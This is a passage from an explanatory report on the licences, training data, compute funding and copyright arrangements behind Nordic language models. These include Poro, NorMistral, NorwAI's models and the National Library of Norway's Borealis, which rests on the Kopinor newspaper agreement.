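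The European Open Source AI Index's *Poro* (2026) lists the instruction-tuned Poro 2 70B model under the Llama 3.3 licence, although its base model was Llama 3.1. This is probably because the team used Llama 3.3 to generate the instruction data. The index also notes that Meta has not disclosed Llama's training data, so nobody can document Poro 2 as thoroughly as the first Poro.

In the model card for AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 Long Base*, the developers still call the model "fully open source", although they name the Llama 3.1 licence in the same sentence.

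### NorMistral and the rights in its training text

The Oslo group also started from a foreign company's weights, but kept the Apache 2.0 licence. It could do so because Mistral AI had released both base models under that licence.

LTG trained its first three 7-billion-parameter models between December 2023 and January 2024, working with HPLT, the University of Turku and the National Library of Norway. Each was trained on 260 billion tokens, made up of six passes over the Norwegian text plus program code. NorMistral-7B-warm started from Mistral's weights, while NorMistral-7B-scratch and NorBLOOM-7B were trained from scratch, NorBLOOM-7B with BLOOM's design. Starting from Mistral's weights made a large difference on the Norwegian reading test, where the warm model scored 64.8 and the scratch version 43.7.

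Velldal wrote in April 2024 that an important principle had been to make all of LTG's models public "without any restrictions on use". Velldal did not argue for the principle, but the group has put some work into following it. For *Instruction-tuned NorMistral-7b-warm*, it avoided every dataset generated by ChatGPT so that it could release the model under Apache 2.0 and allow commercial use. Silo AI and TurkuNLP, by contrast, used Llama's output for Poro 2.

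NorMistral-11B followed in 2024 and was trained on both written forms of Norwegian and on Northern Sámi. Training took 8.5 days on 256 processors. Samuel and colleagues released their code and a new collection of about 13 million words of Northern Sámi from the web. On translation from English into Northern Sámi, the model scored 50.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the next best model scored 28.5. Samuel and colleagues call NorMistral-11B "truly open source", but they concede that the exact data used to train Mistral's weights is unknown.

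LTG released *normistral-11b-warm* under Apache 2.0. In the model card, LTG writes that it uses this licence "to indicate that we do not impose any additional constraints on the model weights", and that it does not own the training data. A licensor can grant only the rights it holds, so if a newspaper claimed that the model reproduced its articles, LTG's licence would not give users the newspaper's permission.

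LTG reduced this risk by leaving out newspaper texts that the National Library shares for non-commercial use only. But much of the remaining text comes from web crawls, and a "publicly available" page may still be under copyright, and its owner may not allow this use. The same is true of Poro, whose Finnish text was about 84% web crawl.

### Whether LUMI required open release

According to slides from LUMI (2023), EuroHPC allocates half of LUMI's computing time through peer review, and the countries that helped pay for the machine share the rest based on their investment. The documents for Poro, Viking and NorMistral-11B all suggest that the models' computing time came from the national shares.

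The Finnish computing time came through CSC, Finland's national computing centre. CSC's *New Finnish LUMI projects on creating open multilingual language models* (September 2023) announced the award to LumiLLM, a project that Pyysalo led with Silo AI as partner. The Viking model card also acknowledges CSC. CSC later gave the same partners computing time for a follow-up project to improve their models.

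In Norway, LTG joined the pilot testing of LUMI's graphics processors in early 2023. Samuel and colleagues credit Norway and Sigma2 with providing the computing time for NorMistral-11B. For the 7B models, LTG says it used LUMI but does not specify which share of the computing time.

The general terms in LUMI (2021) require users to release research results publicly, "preferably for peer review", unless they have agreed otherwise, for example in a commercial contract. LUMI (2026) keeps the clause. A scientific paper would apparently meet this requirement, since neither version mentions model weights. Both versions leave the rights in the work with the users and set no licence for their results.

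Silo AI also had a financial incentive to make its results public. According to LUMI's *Users in Finland*, companies that work with a Finnish university pay nothing if the results are public, while confidential commercial projects pay for their computing time. LUMI had offered companies the same terms in slides from February 2023. Public results need not include open weights, however. In its call for the largest Finnish projects of 2026, CSC asks for open results and lists journal articles, theses and open datasets.

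The Finnish partners committed to more openness than LUMI required. In LumiLLM's project description, they promised to make all the project's tools and models openly available, along with details of the training process. LUMI's users may use their computing time only for the purpose for which it was granted, so the partners would have had difficulty keeping the weights private afterwards. But they wrote that purpose themselves, and LUMI's terms did not require them to use the Apache 2.0 licence or publish checkpoints. The National Library's Borealis was trained partly on LUMI but carries restrictions. LTG's policy of releasing models publicly began before it used LUMI. Velldal traces the group's public models back to 2020, when it trained on a Norwegian cluster.

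### Later releases and OpenEuroLLM

LumiLLM aimed for models of up to 100 billion parameters covering every official European language. Poro and Viking fell well short of that. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that AI Sweden also joined and that Sarlin helps lead, has taken up the larger goal. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced an allocation of 1.5 million processor-hours on LUMI, again from the Finnish share. Pyysalo leads this work with Jonathan Burdge of AMD Silo AI. According to LUMI, the plan is to train thousands of models of different sizes to find the best mix of languages and data before the large training runs.

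The NorMistral team in Oslo has added a reasoning model, *normistral-11b-thinking*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. norallm released it under Apache 2.0, with the same caveat about data. The team also runs it on a free public chat page.

AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* announced two more models in August 2026. Poro 2 8B Long can process about 131,000 tokens at once, 16 times as many as before. Poro 2 8B Math Reasoning, a preview, can reason in Finnish, so Finnish speakers can check its working. AMD describes the maths model, its code and its data as open source, but this is doubtful for the weights, which are derived from Llama. AMD expected to release Poro 3 later in 2026.

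The team used LUMI for this work. AMD's *Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning* reports that they also used a private cluster of 128 newer AMD processors. LUMI's rule on public results does not cover the private cluster, so if AMD moves more of the training there, the openness of future Poro models will depend more on AMD's choice.

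## NorwAI and Borealis: Norwegian models with restricted licences

NorwAI and the National Library of Norway worked with the Oslo group on a research project, but unlike that group, they released their models with restrictions. NorwAI limits who can obtain the weights. The National Library's licence for Borealis applies worldwide, but it forbids services that would replace the newspapers whose text the Library used for training.

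### NorwAI's Nordic licence

NorwAI launched six models on 15 May 2024, each with about 7 or 45 billion parameters. To download one, an applicant accepts a licence on Hugging Face and gives a work or student email address. NorwAI's team takes a day or two to process the request. NorwAI still had its rule about Nordic affiliation in January 2026, while AI Sweden dropped a similar rule after ten months.

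NTNU's *NorLLM License* takes most of its wording from Apache 2.0, including the grant of a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. NTNU added that only organisations based in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland or Iceland may use the models without further consent. These organisations may use the models free of charge for their own purposes but may not resell them. A separate clause gives access to students at Nordic universities.

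NTNU also forbids any purpose that may "negatively impact" health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights, including privacy. This is very broad. The launch programme included a talk by a data scientist from the Oslo police, but the clause could forbid almost any software that helps the police search statements, because such software affects somebody's privacy.

NorwAI has described the permitted uses in different ways. The model card and the launch notice, NorwAI's *National launch of the next gen NorLLM models*, allow commercial use, but in January 2026 Gulla and colleagues wrote that the models were for "research and experimental use". The first description fits the licence better, since a company can use a model to sort its own invoices without reselling anything. It is less clear whether the company could charge customers for a chatbot that runs on the model. Gulla and colleagues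 refer users to the licence on each model card, so a company planning such a product would be wise to ask NTNU first.

NorwAI does not appear to have published a reason for the Nordic limit. Gulla and colleagues call it consistent with the goal of "open access for the Nordic region", which only restates the rule. NorwAI argues on its website that Norway needs control over its own language models, but Norway could control its own copy of a model without keeping the model from everyone else.

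The limit probably has to do with the media companies that supplied text. Schibsted, its newspaper VG and the broadcaster NRK shared data with NorwAI under agreements, and a Schibsted executive chaired NorwAI at the time of the launch. These companies might well have objected to foreign technology firms getting a free model trained on their archives. This is an inference, because NorwAI's documents do not describe the terms of the agreements. The partners' text also made up only 2.2 billion of the 51 billion training tokens. The limit did not come from Mistral, because NorwAI-Mistral-7B started from the same Mistral weights that the Oslo group adapted and released under Apache 2.0.

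### NorwAI's copyright problem and its reluctance to host

Before the launch, NorwAI advertised its training data as free of copyright-protected material. In April 2025 its director, Gulla, wrote in *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond* that some of the data "were not as free from copyrighted content as we had hoped". Gulla planned a new model with a clean dataset and more text from media companies.

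NorwAI released its next model, NorwAI-Magistral-24B, later that year. According to Gulla and colleagues, the share of copyrighted material in the Norwegian text had by then "declined substantially", which suggests that some remained. Web crawls still supplied 52 billion of the 88 billion tokens. NorwAI continued to offer the 2024 models. Its licence does not guarantee that these models are free of infringement, so a company that uses them takes on that risk.

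Small companies and public agencies had asked NorwAI to host the models because they could not run them themselves. Gulla wrote that NorwAI had deliberately avoided this because it considered hosting outside its scope and had neither the mandate nor the resources for a permanent service. It was, however, discussing a trial with its partners. This seems reasonable for a research centre, though hosting would have made the Nordic limit easier to enforce.

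### The Mímir project

The origin of the National Library's restrictions is much better documented. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers complained to the government that developers were training language models on their works, and demanded compensation. The government asked the Library to find out how much a Norwegian model improves when it is trained on copyrighted text.

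The Library ran the resulting project, Mímir, in the first half of 2024 with NorwAI, the Oslo group and Sigma2. The partners built training datasets from the Library's collection and the web, some with copyrighted books and newspapers and some without. They used LUMI to train 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, then ran the same tests on all of them to compare models trained on different kinds of text.

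Sigma2's *Mímir* (2025) reports that the copyrighted material significantly improved the models, particularly on tasks that needed factual accuracy or rich language. Adding fiction, however, seemed to make the models worse.

Mímir gave the publishers evidence that their text was useful, but it could not show what the state should pay for it. The publishers had a stake in the findings, and Brygfjeld writes that rights-holders followed the project through meetings and could "to some extent influence the process", which the Library considered important preparation for negotiations. The project used the same tests for every model, which limits how much the rights-holders could have affected the results.

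### What the Library agreed with Kopinor

On 19 December 2025 the Library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, the Library pays NOK 45 million for 2026 and an inflation-adjusted sum in later years. That is more than the NOK 40 million parliament set aside for the models in 2025.

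In return, the Library may train on the text of Norwegian newspapers, but not on their pictures, and not on magazines or the specialist press. It must leave about a year between the newspapers it uses and the release of a model, so the newspaper data for its 2026 models stops at the end of 2024.

Publishers can withdraw their work at any time, but only from future training. They can also send the Library lists of individual articles to remove, for example because of defamation or privacy, and the Library must act on these every three months. Models that the Library has already released stay available even if the whole agreement ends, which is sensible because it is hard to remove one newspaper from a trained model. The Library can renegotiate or leave the agreement if withdrawals make the remaining text unrepresentative.

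The Library may not give the newspaper text to third parties without the rights-holders' permission. Where it has legal authority to share the text, it may let Norwegian universities train research models on it, but the universities must release those models under the same licence as the Library's own. The Oslo group therefore could not use these newspapers without breaking its policy of unrestricted release.

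Kopinor and the Library attached that licence to the agreement as an appendix. The Library must actively look for breaches, warn offenders in writing, end their licences if they carry on, and keep Kopinor informed. In practice, it can check only public websites and apps.

### The NB-License

The resulting licence, the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), dates from June 2026. Like Apache 2.0, it allows people to use, change, sell and pass on a model free of charge. It adds four conditions:

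- Users must obey the law.
- They must not intentionally use the model to recreate its training data.
- They must not use the names of the Library or the publishers to promote their products without permission.
- They must not offer the public a service whose main purpose is to summarise, copy or otherwise replace the licensed newspapers, unless they have an agreement with the copyright holders.

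Anyone who passes on Borealis or hosts it for others must impose the same conditions. The conditions also apply to a new model trained on its output to perform similarly. Unlike a licensor under Apache 2.0, the Library can end the licence after a breach.

The National Library of Norway says this licence is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, mainly because of its conditions on training data and newspaper services. This is more candid than AI Sweden's description of its GPT-SW3 licence as slightly modified Apache 2.0.

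The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) says the Library wants to protect the owners of the training text. The Library follows what it calls best practices to stop Borealis from reproducing that text. Outsiders would normally check this by trying to extract some of the text, but the licence forbids that. Researchers may still be able to check, because the Kopinor agreement lets the Library share models with research institutions for internal work without these terms.

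Almost nothing in the Borealis licence concerns the harms that worried AI Sweden. A user who writes abusive messages with the model breaches the licence only if the messages are illegal.

### One company, two products

Suppose a Norwegian engineering firm installs the full version of Borealis on its own server so employees can ask it questions about contracts and technical reports. The NB-License allows this, even though the firm is a business. The firm must keep the copyright notices and follow data protection law. An employee may also paste in a newspaper article and ask for a summary, because the assistant's main purpose is not to replace newspapers.

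The firm then decides to sell an app that collects and summarises the morning's stories from Norwegian newspapers, so that readers need not visit the newspapers' websites. The licence forbids this kind of service. It probably does not matter that the model has not trained on that morning's stories, because the condition protects access to the publications and is not limited to articles in the training data. The firm would need an agreement with the copyright holders.

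A newspaper publisher could build the same app, because the Kopinor agreement exempts participating publishers from this condition as long as they have not withdrawn their work. The exemption gives them a reason not to withdraw it.

| Model | Internal document assistant | News-summary app |
|---|---|---|
| NorwAI's 2024 models | Allowed for an approved Nordic firm | Doubtful, because of the ban on resale |
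| Borealis, full version | Allowed | Forbidden without the copyright holders' agreement |
| Borealis, open version | Allowed under Google's terms | Not forbidden by the NB-License, which does not apply, but copyright law and Google's terms still do |

As the last row shows, the firm could avoid the NB-License by choosing the Library's own open version. How much the restriction protects newspapers therefore depends on how much better the full version is.

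### Borealis with and without the newspapers

The Library had published a preview of Borealis three days after signing the Kopinor agreement. The National Library of Norway (2026) released the finished family on 26 May 2026, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size comes in a full and an open version, both built on Google's Gemma 3. Their training data differs only in that the full version's includes about 10,000 tasks in writing headlines and opening paragraphs for newspaper articles.

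The Library measured only "slight improvements" from these tasks, and only on some metrics. It reported each model's best score from several test runs, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. Picking the best run tends to favour lucky results, so a slight difference may be partly due to chance. Writing 10,000 headlines is also a poor test of a newspaper archive's value. The Library expected larger differences only after pretraining a model on the articles.

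For now, a developer loses very little by choosing the open version. "Open" here refers to the training data, and the model still carries Google's Gemma licence. That licence allows commercial use but forbids a list of uses, and anyone who passes the model on must forbid them too. Users of the full version must follow both licences.

The Library also trained Borealis to behave more safely, whereas NorwAI did not specifically train any of its models to avoid toxic output. The Library first gave the Borealis models written instructions on how to behave, then trained them to act the same way without the instructions. This made most of them slightly worse at other tasks. The training still helps ordinary users, whom the licence does little to protect from harmful output.

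### Pretraining on newspapers

On 10 August 2026 the Library launched a new set of models with two government ministers present. According to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, these were the first models for Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, to use copyrighted newspaper text in both pretraining and fine-tuning. MBL, the newspaper publishers' association that had negotiated the deal, welcomed the launch in *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026) and wrote that Norway was taking a leading role in making models trained on licensed text freely available.

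The Library's AI lab followed on 21 August with a preview of a larger model, again under the NB-License. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview* is based on Google's Gemma 4 and has 26 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion for each token. The lab warns that it has not finished the safety training and that the model may follow harmful instructions.

The licensed newspapers contributed 3.5 billion words to the preview's training data, about a tenth of the total. Only 318 million of these words were in Nynorsk, so the lab repeated them ten times to match the amount of Bokmål. Luukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that repetition quickly loses value after four passes, so the newspapers may help Nynorsk less than their share of the final mix suggests.

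The model card does not compare the preview with a version trained without newspapers. Such a comparison would show whether Mímir's result still holds for a model that builds on Gemma's earlier training.

### Google's part in a national model

In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, Nygård-Hansen (2026) praised the state for paying for journalism but warned against calling the result sovereign, since an important part of the technology is still American. At the August launch, the Library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, had said that the Library had to build on Google's models to have a chance.

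The Library's own figures support both of them. NbAiLab's *borealis-1b* estimates that tuning Borealis took about 0.015% of the computation Google used to train the largest Gemma 3 model. The later pretraining on newspapers presumably took more, but the Library could hardly have paid for Google's share of the work from its budget. Norwegian users can still run the models on their own machines. Nygård-Hansen ran the 4-billion-parameter version on a laptop and found it worked very well.

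Using Gemma also complicates the claim that Borealis is a lawful alternative. The Kopinor agreement opens by criticising technology giants for building AI "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works", but a later clause excludes any training the Library's starting models have already had. The agreement therefore makes the Library's use of Norwegian newspapers lawful but does not cover the data Google used to train Gemma.

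Aas and Larsen (2026) reported in *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene* that the AI researcher Morten Goodwin was more hopeful and thought the new models could make a difference.

### What publishers and authors think of the deal

The newspapers and their journalists are pleased so far. Greger (2026), in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, reported in November that publishers and rights-holders would split the first NOK 45 million equally. Journalists who write text would typically get NOK 2,000 to 4,000 each, and some at small local papers close to 10,000. Dag Idar Tryggestad, leader of the Norwegian Union of Journalists, said the recognition that their work had value mattered more than the money.

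The annual price comes to about 1.3 øre a word for the 3.5 billion words in the August preview, or a little over NOK 6 for a 500-word article. Pernille Børset, who heads MBL's legal department, told Greger that it had been hard to find a clear price level because nobody had done this before. MBL will review the payment and the terms of use. Either side can end the agreement from January 2028.

Book publishers and authors are much less happy. Kopinor and the Library have negotiated a similar agreement for books, but the government's proposed 2027 budget included no money for it. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the non-fiction writers' association accused the culture minister of leaving the project half done. They argued that books offer long, connected texts, complex reasoning and specialist knowledge that newspapers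 lack.

The writers have a financial interest in the agreement, but Mímir gives them some support. It also suggests that the government could begin with non-fiction, because fiction did not seem to help the models. That would be awkward for Kopinor, which also represents novelists.
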